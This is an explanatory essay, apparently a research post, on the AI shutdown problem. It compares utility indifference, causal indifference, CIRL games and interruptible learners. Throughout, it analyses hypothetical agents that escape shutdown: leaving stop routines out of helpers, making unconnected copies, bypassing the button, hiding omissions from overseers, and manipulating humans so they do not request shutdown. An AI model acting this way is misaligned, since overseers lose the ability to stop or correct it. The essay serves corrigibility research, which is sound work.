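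His claim that indifference requires the sacrifice is too strong if indifference only means that the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Causal indifference, a later variant, has that property but still gives the agent a reason to prepare. The sacrifice follows from the stronger result Armstrong wanted, that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser until the change.

### Did Armstrong's version avoid the failure?

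Directly after discussing helpers, Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version of indifference "averts this particular failure mode" but still leads to bad gambles. They cite Armstrong's workshop paper, which was then forthcoming. In the footnote to the published version, Armstrong concedes that the agent could create subagents that lack the updating component.

If "this particular failure mode" means the failure to keep helpers stoppable, the published formula does not prevent it. In the machinery example, the agent that leaves out the stop routine still scores 100 after the change of values, and the agent that includes it scores 99. The original 2010 formula doesn't prevent it either, because it makes the agent act as though the shutdown signal could never get through. The agent therefore ignores damage in the worlds where the signal does get through.

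Armstrong's version avoids another failure, which Soares and colleagues describe next. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the correction term f, the agent's score for a first action is the normal utility it expects if no press follows. Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm raises the score from 5 to 10. The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown after bad news, as if this prevented the bad news.

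Armstrong's agent gains nothing from the arm. It plans for the case in which a random event blocks the shutdown signal, and blocking the signal does not change how the coin lands. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, but the signal is blocked and the agent keeps running with a score of 0. Its expected score is therefore 5 with or without the arm.

The remark about bad gambles also fits this reading. An agent that plans as though the signal will certainly be blocked would stake 1 point to win 2 if the signal is blocked, even when the chance of that is one in a million. So Soares and colleagues may have had the coin problem in mind, although their sentence comes at the end of the passage on helpers. They may also have seen a draft that included Armstrong's small tweak. Neither paper settles the matter, but Armstrong later counted the helper problem against indifference in *Corrigibility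 thoughts I*.

With some wirings, his random event makes the helper problem worse. If the construction machines listen to the button directly, a press will halt them even when the random event has blocked the signal to the parent, which is the case the parent plans for. If the chance of a press is 0.5 and a halted project is worth 0, the stoppable software scores 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 and the unstoppable software scores 100. The parent would now give up as much as 50 points to avoid having stoppable machines. If the machines instead receive the signal only after it has passed the random event, the gap shrinks to the one point lost to the stop routine.

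### Could another way of combining the utilities work?

Any agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed has the same failure, regardless of the formula used to combine U_N and U_S. A new formula could help only if there is another reasonable way to state the requirement that the agent maximise U_N before the button is pressed and U_S afterwards.

A plan in the three-step model consists of a first action and a rule that picks a second action for each possible observation. The demand fixes the rule, since the agent must maximise U_S if it observes a press and U_N if it does not. If the designer also requires the first action to maximise U_N on the supposition that no press occurs, the whole plan is fixed except for the choice between tied actions. Many different utility functions lead to this plan, so the designer has fixed the behaviour before choosing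 one of them.

The designer can still change the demand on the first action. Armstrong's version supposes that a random event blocks the signal, rather than that nobody presses the button. This changes what the agent does about the coin toss but leaves the machinery unstoppable. Other changes might do better, but the designer would have to argue that the agent still counts as maximising U_N before the press. A proof can't show which demand best captures what the programmers wanted.

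A later post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, argues that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions on its preferences. The first is a weak form of indifference, which seems necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be robustly indifferent to an event such as its shutdown. The second, called "sane pure bets", constrains preferences between actions that make the event equally likely. The proof is not about helpers, but the second condition applies to a choice between stoppable and unstoppable software when both lead to the same chance of a press.

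### The argument about the offset

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein identified the dilemma that the Arbital article describes for an agent that makes many choices in a row. The article sets two goals for an off-switch. First, the agent should approve of keeping the shutdown function in its own code and preserve the behaviour in any subagents or successors. Second, it should try neither to prevent nor to cause a press of the switch. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argue that the correction term serves the second goal at the expense of the first.

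The article calls the correction an offset and attributes its formula, which has separate normal and shutdown utilities, to Armstrong's 2010 report. That report uses a single utility function and averages over groups of worlds with a shared history. The earlier version still has the same problem, because it also subtracts the value of the branch in which the shutdown happens.

Suppose the agent judges the future by today's offset. On Monday, running is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0, so the offset is 100. The agent holds a lottery ticket. If the ticket wins on Tuesday, running will be worth 500, the offset will rise to 500, and the agent will then let the programmers press the button.

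On Monday, however, the agent scores that same future with an offset of 100. A winning agent gets 500 if it keeps running and 100 if it shuts down, so on Monday it prefers that its Tuesday self resist. If there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button, on Monday the agent expects its indifference on Tuesday to lose it 0.5 × 400 = 200 points. An agent that can rewrite its code on Monday therefore has a reason to remove the recalculation meant to keep it indifferent.

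Writing all the future offsets into the utility function from the start removes the disagreement between Monday's agent and Tuesday's, but then the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown function. Neither version is reflectively stable, because an agent that can modify itself removes either its indifference or its ability to shut down.

Theorem 6 covers a single choice before a single press, so a designer might try to avoid it by holding the correction fixed while the agent chooses and updating it afterwards. The Monday example shows why an agent that foresees the updates would not leave them in place.

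### Interruptible learners

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong obtained positive results for a narrower problem. According to the Arbital article's account of their work, a learning agent is interruptible if the programmers can, for example, force it to do nothing for three rounds without it learning to prevent such interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that learn from rewards and found that some standard designs were already interruptible.

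A Q-learner values each situation by the best option available from it. For example, a corridor might lead to a reward of 10, but with programmers stopping the agent there half the time and leaving it with nothing, while a detour leads to a reward of 8 without interruptions. The Q-learner still values the corridor at 10, because its best option there would bring 10, and keeps using it. A Sarsa learner, a related design, averages over what actually happens to it, so it comes to value the corridor at 5 and learns to avoid interruption by taking the detour. Orseau and Armstrong's simple correction is to update a Sarsa learner after an interruption as though it had taken its best action and received the expected reward.

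They also considered AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that plans on the assumption that its future versions will take the action with the highest reward. They proved that, with the necessary modifications, these agents still approach optimal behaviour in the long run despite interruptions. News reports presented the work as a general solution to the off-switch problem, a claim neither author appears to have made.

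The results assume that the agents do not reflect on their own design or modify it. They therefore bear on the second of Arbital's two goals but do not address the first, which includes subagents. The article attributes the success to the inability of Q-learners and AIXI to represent being interrupted. This inability would not help with subagents, because an agent that cannot represent an interruption has no reason to build a machine that responds to one.

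A commenter on the article expected corrigibility to follow from some kind of intellectual humility, and thought that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking it. On this view, a designer should make the agent properly uncertain about what people want. Carey tested a form of that idea, and the subagent problem recurred when he added indifference to it.

### A game with a faulty reward function

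In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what the human values, and learns more from the human's behaviour. Earlier work had shown that such a system has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined what happens when the programmers have made a mistake in the system's reward function.

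In his simplest game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's values and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, the system's reward function contains a sign error, so it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. A faulty system therefore values the risky action at 2 or more and takes it whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

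An option to shut down doesn't help if the system can decline it, because the faulty system is certain that continuing is better. A hard-coded shutdown does help. When the human recommends the safe action first and shutdown second, a working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, and the average is 0.9. But if the faulty system can bypass the point where the human can stop it, it does so, and the average is negative again.

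Carey then looked for a shutdown reward that would keep the system from bypassing the button. A large reward makes even a working system shut down, so the human gets nothing from the system. He next tried what he calls a very naive form of utility indifference, in which the shutdown reward equals what the system would have expected to receive by continuing from the button.

The result depends on how bypassing the button affects the system's reward. For example, suppose a faulty system is certain that θ is 1 and so expects a reward of 2 + 52 = 54 from carrying on. Its reward for shutting down is then also 54. If the system loses 1 point by bypassing the button, it expects only 53 from doing so, so it goes to the button and lets the human turn it off. If it gains 1 point instead, it expects 55 and avoids the button. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, since the system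 might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

| Reward for shutting down | Bypassing the button | Faulty system | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Available | Bypasses the button | Negative |
| Very large | Available | Shuts down, as does a working system | Zero |
| Equal to the value of carrying on from the button | Slightly costly | Accepts shutdown | Positive |
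| Equal to the value of carrying on from the button | Slightly profitable | Bypasses the button | Negative |

The two games in the last rows can also represent the creation of a subagent. In this reading, the bypass is a self-modification that removes the parts of the system that take the safe action and carry out a shutdown, leaving an agent that the human cannot stop. Carey concludes that this form of indifference also fails to make systems preserve their shutdown properties in subagents.

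Carey's model contains no separate helper, so it is weaker evidence about construction machinery than about successors. But it shows that the failure does not depend on the exact form of f. His compensation depends on the system's prospects when it reaches the button, while f depends on the system's first action, yet in both designs a small gain determines whether the system stays stoppable.

Carey also considered setting the reward for shutting down equal to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. This removes the advantage of the bypass, but often leaves the system with no preferred action. The designer could add a rule that the system follows the human's recommendation whenever it is indifferent. But the system is indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever it can shut down, so it would defer to the human at all those points, and there would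 be little reason to make it autonomous. Carey left the problem unresolved.

He thought a better design would have a small, verified module that checks for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and it should have "some small incentive" to keep it even under a wide range of programming errors. Exact indifference can leave the system with no incentive to remove the module when keeping it doesn't reduce the system's expected utility, but it never gives the system a positive incentive to keep it.

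### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt returned to the question in 2023 with a causal model of shutdown. Their running example is a chatbot that aims to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might manipulate the person into continuing, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window. The model includes the system's decisions, the human's request, the shutdown itself, and the human's utility, where 0 is neutral.

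They call a system shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

- **Obedience.** If somebody set the human's request to "shut down" from outside, the system and all its subagents would certainly stop.
- **Vigilance.** The system behaves so that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, stopping the system would be better than letting it proceed. A human who asks for shutdown more often than necessary still counts as vigilant.
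- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0. This prevents the system from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. They also define a weaker version, which requires only that neither the system nor any subagent keeps running when the human requests shutdown. A system can satisfy the weaker version even if it would disobey a shutdown request in situations where the human would not make one.

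These definitions concern a system's behaviour and its results, whereas the five desiderata of 2015 concern incentives. Under them, a system that leaves one unstoppable helper running is disobedient, whatever its motives. Carey and Everitt argue that a behavioural definition is easier to test because nobody needs access to the system's internals. Nayebi (2026) still uses the older list, restating all five desiderata as a definition of corrigibility.

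Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable system:

1. Every first decision that is best under the normal utility, supposing no shutdown request, keeps the human vigilant.
2. After every such first decision, some second decision rule would still obey each request that the human makes.
3. Whatever the system does, each instruction keeps some positive probability.
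4. Shutting down is never harmful on average, whatever the system has done.

The system makes its first decision as though no shutdown request will come, so Condition 1 guarantees vigilance and Condition 2 guarantees that obedience is still possible. The shutdown utility penalises a system or subagent that is still running, and the remaining step is to make this penalty, k, large enough that the system obeys at its second decision.

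Suppose the expected normal utility, given no request, is always between −100 and 100. A plan that disobeys with probability 0.1 then scores at most 100 − 0.1 × k, and an obedient plan scores at least −100, so any k above 2,000 makes obedience the better choice. The required k grows as the probability of disobedience shrinks, but the model has a finite number of plans, so some k is large enough for all of them.

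Condition 2 assumes that the subagent problem does not arise, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that indifferent agents may build incorrigible subagents. Their corresponding result for causal indifference requires only that an obedient plan exists, regardless of how it ranks under the normal utility.

Their worked counterexample in the appendix concerns manipulation instead. The human is equally likely to want the system on or off, and asks for what they want unless the system manipulates them. A manipulated human sometimes fails to request shutdown when they want it. Manipulating the human increases the system's normal reward by γ, which must be positive but can be arbitrarily small.

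The indifferent system manipulates to collect γ and then does exactly what the human asks. If the human wants it off but does not say so, it stays on and the human's utility is −4. The human's average utility over all cases is −1/4, which is worse than shutting down. The system is obedient, so Condition 2 holds, but the human is no longer vigilant, so Condition 1 fails.

Indifference removes an agent's motive to manipulate the human to change the chance of a request. The agent may still manipulate the human when doing so benefits it in other ways, just as it may still build unstoppable machinery when that takes fewer resources. In this example, an agent with causal indifference chooses the same manipulative plan, so even a method that keeps helpers stoppable can leave the human unable to give the right instruction.

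The example becomes a case about helpers if the first decision is whether to leave the stop routine out of the machinery, which saves γ, and the human always asks for what they want. Running adds 1 to the system's normal reward, so the indifferent system compares 1 + γ with 1 and leaves the routine out. Its second decision is to obey every request, but half the time the human asks for a shutdown and the machines keep running. If that is worth −4 to the human, and a running project that they want is worth 1, their average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5.

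## Would the agent build stoppable helpers anyway?

An indifferent agent leaves out a stop routine only when that gains it something under U_N. The failure would therefore seldom matter if stoppable helpers were nearly always the better option, and there are reasons to expect that they often would be. A builder that keeps control of its machines can move them when its plans change. Suppliers could sell parts with a stop function more cheaply than parts without one. A software agent can also get a capable helper by copying itself, and the copy would have the same shutdown behaviour.

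### Helpers that the parent can retarget

Koen Holtman makes the case for control in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. His agent runs a car factory, and a button tells it to stop making petrol cars. Once the button is pressed, the agent loses points for every petrol car it finishes. Suppose it sets up a helper that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown reward counts only fully assembled cars, so it gives the agent no reason to build a stop function into the helper.

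Holtman expects the agent would usually build stoppable helpers anyway. When events are hard to predict, an agent cannot be sure which sub-goals it will pursue later, so helpers it can stop and reassign are worth more to it, even if the controls use extra resources.

The construction project shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the agent can choose between diggers that follow a fixed plan and diggers that take new orders. If the plan holds, the fixed diggers are worth 100 under U_N and the controllable ones 99. If the ground turns out too soft and the plan has to change, the fixed diggers keep digging in the wrong place and are worth 40, while the controllable ones are worth 90. If the plan has a chance c of changing, the expected values are 100 − 60c for the fixed diggers and 99 − 9c for the controllable ones. The agent therefore prefers the controllable diggers when c exceeds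 1/51, or about 2%. Few building projects are that predictable, so on these figures the agent would nearly always keep control.

However, c is the chance that the plan changes assuming nobody presses the button. A press would change the agent's goals more than soft ground would, but it adds nothing to c. If the ground is certain to be firm, the agent picks the fixed diggers even when it thinks a press is 90% likely. Holtman's simulated agent will stop production to improve a petrol-car line just before a press, although it will never use the improvement.

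The incentive also favours control by the parent, which is different from control by the overseers. Suppose the agent has a third option, diggers that take its orders and also listen to the overseers' button directly, and that the extra receiver costs half a point. With c at 0.1, the scores are:

| Diggers | If the plan holds | If the plan changes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 100 | 40 | 94 |
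| Take orders from the parent | 99 | 90 | 98.1 |
| Take orders from the parent and listen to the button | 98.5 | 89.5 | 97.6 |

The parent agent chooses the diggers that obey only itself. They can still be stoppable, because once the overseers press the button, the parent tries to maximize U_S and can send the stop order over the link it built for its own use. But the overseers then depend on the parent to pass the signal on. If they press the button because the parent has crashed, the diggers keep digging. A link that carries new orders once a day may be fast enough for changes of plan but far too slow for an emergency. The parent may also stop maintaining the link once the diggers start their last job, since it will have no further orders for them.

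Another weakness of the engine plant is that the parent may be able to stop it but have no reason to. In Holtman's example, the agent keeps making electric cars after the button press, so it may have a use for the plant's workers and steel. An agent that is shutting down has no other use for them. If its shutdown utility doesn't account for the engines, it can switch itself off and leave the plant running.

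Holtman does not prove that the incentive to keep control is strong enough. He assumes that it will satisfy Desideratum 4 for helpers like the engine plant, and says that extra safety layers to strengthen it would be welcome. The assumption is most plausible for long-lived equipment that takes many resources to build and has several possible uses. It is least plausible for single-task helpers that take few resources to build, because the parent can abandon them and make new ones when plans change. It also becomes less plausible as the agent gets better at prediction, because c falls.

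### Cheaper parts with a stop function

Holtman's other suggestion is to make stoppable helpers cheaper. He considers the problem solved if the easiest way to make a helper is to buy components on the open market, and society ensures that helpers built from those components always cost less with a built-in stop function than without one.

A discount works on any agent that has a use for the money it saves, so unlike a penalty written into U_N, it does not require the programmers to have scored runaway machinery correctly.

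By Theorem 6, though, the discount has to outweigh everything the agent could gain under U_N from an unstoppable part. Let s be the discount's value to the agent and b the normal utility it loses by using a part with a stop function. If an unstoppable part is worth 100, a stoppable one is worth 100 − b + s, so the agent buys the stoppable part only if s is larger than b. A discount worth 3 points is enough when the agent loses 1 point. It is not enough if the agent runs machines in a deep tunnel, where the signal keeps dropping out and halting the work, and those halts reduce its normal utility by 5 points. To cover every job, the discount has to exceed the largest b that the agent will ever meet.

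The agent might also buy the cheaper part and take the stop function out. If removal costs r, the altered part is worth 100 + s − r. The agent keeps a working stop function only if b is smaller than both s and r. With the discount fixed at 3 points, the possibilities include these:

| Cost of the stop function in use, b | Cost of removing it, r | Unstoppable part | Stoppable part | Stoppable part, altered | Agent's choice |
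|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 102 | 101 | Keeps the stop function |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 102.5 | Removes it |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 99 | Buys the unstoppable part |

In the middle row, a bigger discount would not help, because the agent gets it either way. The manufacturer would have to make the stop function harder to remove, for instance by building it into a chip that the part cannot run without.

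An indifferent agent ignores the danger a machine poses after a press, so a crane and a garden sprinkler need the same discount if the agent would gain equally by doing without their stop functions. A regulator would therefore have to base discounts on that gain rather than on danger. The gain may be hard to estimate if the agent finds uses for equipment that people have not thought of.

The standard would also have to specify whose signal the part obeys. A part that stops for its owner gives control to the parent agent, which the retargeting argument already implies. For the overseers to stop the part directly, it must respond to their button.

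Price controls suit machinery and chips, which the agent has to get from somebody else, but they have much less effect on software. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent writes the control program itself, so there is no seller to offer it a discount.

### Copies of the parent

Elliott Thornley makes his argument about copying while discussing a different shutdown design, his POST-Agents Proposal. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the whole course of an agent's operation until shutdown. The idea is to train an agent to prefer one trajectory to another only when both end at the same time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports experiments that train small language models this way, with a reward that falls when a model repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length.

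Thornley concedes that the structure of these preferences does not rule out creating subagents. The agent would create them if that looked good enough for each possible length of trajectory. But he points out that making a perfect copy of an artificial agent is "as easy as copying and pasting a long list of parameters", and that the copy will allow shutdown if the original does. To make an equally capable helper that resists shutdown, the agent would have to alter the parameters without making the helper less capable. That would probably take training, and the agent would then have its own problem of getting the helper to do what it wants.

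An exact copy of a utility-indifferent parent has the same utility function U, so by Theorem 3 it shuts down if it observes a press. But copying the parameters does not copy the connection to the shutdown button, so a copy installed on a computer at a remote site receives the signal only if somebody connects it. If making the connection lowers the parent's utility by a tenth of a point and brings it no other benefit, the parent leaves it out, and the copy keeps working even after somebody presses the button.

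Even a copy connected to the shutdown button is as willing as its parent to build unstoppable helpers. Suppose the parent makes ten copies, and each writes control software for a different building site. All ten will leave out a stop routine if including it would lower their expected utility at all. When the overseers press the button, the parent and its copies shut down, but the machinery at all ten sites keeps running.

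How hard it is to make an altered copy depends on how the designer built the agent. Thornley's point is strongest when the willingness to shut down is spread through a neural network's parameters, where nobody can easily separate it from the agent's abilities. A separate safeguard, such as Armstrong's central filter or Carey's small shutdown module, is easier for people to check, but the parent can also leave it out of a copy more easily.

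### Helpers that the parent trains

Thornley cites the legal scholar Peter Salib on the difficulty of training a new agent. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI faces the same danger that people do. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might create a stronger system to collect steel, and the new system might start taking apart the hardware that the first one runs on.

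Giving the new system the same training objective does not remove the danger, because a system can learn a goal that only correlated with reward during training. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were always scarce. When moved to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Similarly, an AI that values bending metal into paperclips might train a successor that prefers to cast them. Salib adds that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to change them back.

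*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) had reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which a paperclip-making AI declines to switch on a second AI that could take all its resources. Salib questions the model's assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem.

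These arguments give an indifferent parent a reason for caution. A helper that seizes the construction site for its own ends lowers U_N, and that loss counts even if nobody presses the button. But the parent wants a helper that serves U_N, which need not obey the button and might even refuse to stop because stopping would lower U_N. Salib also accepts that an AI that had solved the alignment problem could improve itself without this risk. The most capable parents would then lose this reason for caution, and could train successors to pursue U_N and omit the shutdown behaviour whenever including it would lower U_N at all.

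Salib notes that even exact copies can have conflicting goals. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, its copy wants to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so the two compete for metal. He thinks such self-referring goals are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. A parent with such a goal has a reason to keep its copies under control, or to use simpler tools instead.

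The copying argument leaves out simple helpers. Thornley's difficulty is changing an agent's dispositions while keeping its capabilities, but a program that steers a digger needs very few of the parent's capabilities and doesn't threaten to overpower it. Small language models fall between such a program and a full copy, and an AI can already make them. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so after a single general prompt, then tried out improvements when he asked for them. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that made it, so this informal trial shows that an AI can easily get a helper without copying itself, but not that it can easily make an equal with different dispositions.

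### Would the overseers notice?

Thornley also argues that people would probably catch attempts to create subagents. An agent trained under his proposal won't sacrifice anything to make an early shutdown less likely, so it won't sacrifice anything to hide its actions for that purpose. He adds that it is much easier to watch for an agent creating others that resist shutdown than to watch for every possible form of resistance.

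An indifferent agent is also open in this way, but only to a degree. Suppose its software is worth 100 points and lacks the stop routine, and hiding the omission would lower the agent's score by 1 point. If the overseers would respond to the discovery by pressing the button, the agent does better to leave the code in plain view, because f compensates it for the press. But the overseers might instead leave the button unpressed and order the agent to rewrite the software. If the rewriting and the delay would reduce the project's value to 94, the agent does better by hiding the omission and scoring 99. Indifference removes only the motive to hide things to avoid a button press, so overseers who correct the agent by other means give it a reason for secrecy.

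They also have to know what to look for. A large training run may be conspicuous because it uses a lot of computing power, but a control program without a stop routine looks like ordinary work, and somebody has to read it closely to notice that the routine is missing.

### Which helpers do the arguments cover?

The advantages can add up because they all count under U_N. If a stop function lowers U_N by 5 points, a discount that adds 3 and a retargeting benefit that adds 2.5 are together enough to make the agent keep it. But these advantages do not apply equally to every kind of helper.

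| Helper | Value of retargeting | Cheaper stoppable parts | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the parent | Favours a copy that takes the parent's orders | Matter only if the copy needs new hardware | Preserves shutdown behaviour if the copy receives the signal |
| Newly trained successor | Little help once the parent is gone | Matter only for its hardware | Discourages the parent from making one until it can align it |
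| Machinery that the parent buys | Favours control if the machinery has other uses | Favour a stop function while b is below both s and r | No help |
| Software that the parent writes for one job | Favours control only if the job may change | No help | No help |
| Hired person or outside agent | Favours a contract that the parent can cancel | No help | No help |

The parent cannot set a hired contractor's dispositions by copying or training, so whether it can stop the contractor depends largely on the contract. If the contractor charges 1 point extra for the right to cancel at any time, a parent with uncertain plans will buy that right and can use it to stop the work after the shutdown button is pressed. A parent with firm plans will save the point and sign a contract it cannot cancel.

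The heavy machinery in the 2015 example belongs to the category of software written for one job. The parent agent has a reason to keep control of it only if that job might change.

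## Can the agent be made to prepare for a button press without trying to influence it?

A parent that writes software for a job that won't change has no reason to include a stop routine unless the designer gives it one. With the simple switch, the parent prepares for a press but may also try to prevent it, while with the correction term it does neither. Since 2014, several people have looked for a design in which the agent prepares without interfering. In most of their proposals, the agent plans for a press as though something it can't affect decides whether the button is pressed.

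### Conditioning on a press and setting the button

The idea grew out of the coin example, in which Soares and colleagues found that the correction term can make an agent press its own button. An agent that just watches a coin toss worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails scores 5, but one that builds an arm to press the button on tails scores 10. The arm removes tails from the cases without a press, which are the ones the agent averages over, but doesn't affect the coin.

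By the same reasoning, the agent treats a one-in-a-million prize as certain if every losing ticket leads to a press. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after each disappointment, so that the programmers press the button. The agent also has an incentive to change people who tend to shut it down after events it counts as very good. Soares and colleagues compared this behavior to a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world and so recommends "managing the news". They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem and left the details to later work.

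The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator provides such reasoning. Someone who sees that a barometer's needle has dropped should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not, because the finger has replaced the air pressure as the cause of the reading. Conditioning is like seeing the needle drop, and the do-operator is like pushing it down. To calculate with do(no press), we cut the button off from everything that normally determines its state, fix it as unpressed, and work out the consequences, while leaving the causes of a press at their ordinary probabilities.

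In the coin example, do(no press) leaves heads and tails equally likely even if the arm exists, so both options score 5. If building the arm lowers the score even slightly, the agent won't build it.

This does not by itself make the agent build stoppable helpers. An agent that maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] still scores the unstoppable construction software at 100 and the stoppable kind at 99, so it chooses the unstoppable kind. Its score has to include the press case too. The Arbital article on utility indifference considers an agent that conditions in the ordinary way but gives the press case a fixed weight of 0.25. This agent scores the unstoppable software at 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−1,000) = −175 and the stoppable software at 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 0 = 74.25, so it writes the stop routine.

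But that agent would still build the arm. The article's example is an asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits itself to pressing it if the asteroid strikes. This makes a strike very unlikely given an unpressed button, which raises the part of the score with weight 0.75, even though the button can't deflect the asteroid. A designer needs the fixed weight to avoid the failure with the helpers and the do-operator to avoid the failure with the coin.

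### Causal indifference

Causal indifference combines them. If w is the weight on the press case, the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

(1 − w) × E[U_N | do(no press)] + w × E[U_S | do(press)]

A plan here includes the agent's first action and what it will do after seeing the button. Carey and Everitt credit the design to Jessica Taylor, who described it in 2016. In their version, the agent adds the two expectations with equal weight.

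Taylor gave the idea a physical form, much like Armstrong's arrangement with the explosives. A hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε, it jams the button so nobody can push it. With the same probability, it pushes the button itself. Otherwise it does nothing, and the button works as usual. The agent sees the button but not the die. Its utility function counts U_N only if the mechanism jams the button and U_S only if the mechanism pushes it, with weights 1 − w and w. In both cases, it makes no difference whether anyone pushes or guards the button, so the agent has no reason to do either. When w is close to 0, the design becomes a variant of ordinary utility indifference.

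Until it learns whether the button is pressed, a causally indifferent agent maximises a mixture of U_N and U_S. Taylor expected it to gather resources and put off important decisions, because it will soon learn which function it has to maximise. Suppose that pouring the foundations today is worth 100 under U_N and −50 under U_S, while pouring them tomorrow is worth 95 and 0. With w = 0.5, pouring today scores 25 and pouring tomorrow scores 47.5, so the agent waits. A pure U_N-maximiser would pour them today. Causal indifference therefore does not satisfy the strong reading of Desideratum 5, on which the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press.

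Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to keep its helpers stoppable. Carey and Everitt prove that a causally indifferent agent is fully shutdown instructable if some obedient plan exists and the agent's best plans keep the human vigilant and leave shutdown harmless on average. As in their result for utility indifference, the shutdown utility subtracts a penalty k if the agent or any of its helpers is still running, and a large enough k makes obedience the better choice.

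Under utility indifference, the penalty affects only the agent's decision after the press, when the unstoppable software might already exist. Under causal indifference, it also affects the agent's choice of which software to write. Carey and Everitt conclude that causally indifferent agents "refrain from creating incorrigible subagents". The guarantee is also stronger than the one for utility indifference because do(press) covers situations in which the human would never have asked for a shutdown.

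The vigilance condition is a large assumption. An agent that plans as though the request comes from outside sees no benefit in the human being well informed when they make it. This is why the agent in Carey and Everitt's counterexample clouds the human's judgement for an arbitrarily small reward, even though it will obey whatever the human then says.

### The repairs proposed in 2014

Readers of the forum LessWrong had worked out much of this two years before Taylor. Nate Soares, under the username So8res (2014), presented the corrigibility paper there in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, where FAI stands for friendly AI. Many commenters tried to fix the paper's proposal.

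After a button press, the 2015 formula compensates the agent with the average U_N of the cases without a press. A commenter called Karl changed this to the best U_N the agent could still have obtained, given what it has just observed. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, that best U_N is 0, so the agent no longer gains from the arm. But Karl's agent plans as though it will keep maximising U_N after a press, so it still leaves out the stop routine.

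Another commenter, lackofcheese, wanted to solve the helper problem too, and first suggested adding the expected shutdown utility to the score. The agent would then maximise E[U_N | no press] + E[U_S | press]. Karl pointed out that it would manage the news from both sides, causing a press after events that were bad for U_N and preventing one after events that were bad for U_S. In reply, lackofcheese produced a formula that scores every observation under both functions, with a fixed number p as the weight:

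- If no press occurs: (1 − p) × U_N, plus p × the best U_S still obtainable
- If a press occurs: p × U_S, plus (1 − p) × the best U_N still obtainable

Under this formula, the unstoppable software scores (1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000 whether or not the programmers press the button. As with the correction term, the score does not depend on the chance of a press, but it still includes the 1,000 points of damage. Karl's proposal is the limit as p approaches 0.

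So8res rewrote this with the do-operator. If the button isn't pressed, the agent receives U_N plus E[U_S | do(press)], and if it is pressed, the agent receives U_S plus E[U_N | do(no press)]. He thought this seemed to meet all the desiderata in the paper, but said he and his colleagues weren't too confident in it yet because they had taken a while to notice the "managing the news" problem in their first version.

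He also saw a weakness that matters for helpers, which is that the expectations in the formula are those of one particular agent. Suppose the parent wrongly believes that a certain type of digger always halts on command, and it builds a helper with the same utility function, including the parent's estimates. The helper may know that these diggers don't always halt, but it still gets full credit for using them, so it has an incentive to look for places where the parent was wrong. So8res raised this possibility but didn't work out how such a helper would exploit the errors.

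### The weight and the scale

How large must the weight be? With weight w on the press case, the construction software scores as follows:

- Unstoppable: (1 − w) × 100 + w × (−1,000)
- Stoppable: (1 − w) × 99 + w × 0

The stoppable software scores higher when 1,000 × w is greater than 1 − w, which means w must exceed 1/1,001. That looks like an easy condition to meet, and the simple switch set the same threshold for the chance of a press. But a causally indifferent agent can't push w below the threshold by deceiving its programmers, because w is part of its utility function, not one of its beliefs.

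Dividing U_S by 1,000 makes the unstoppable software worth −1 after a press and leaves the stoppable software at 0. This doesn't change what U_S says the agent should do once the programmers press the button, because rescaling a utility function preserves its ranking of options. But the stoppable software now scores higher only when w > 1 − w, which means w must exceed 1/2. At 1/2, the weight in Carey and Everitt's version, the two kinds of software tie at 49.5.

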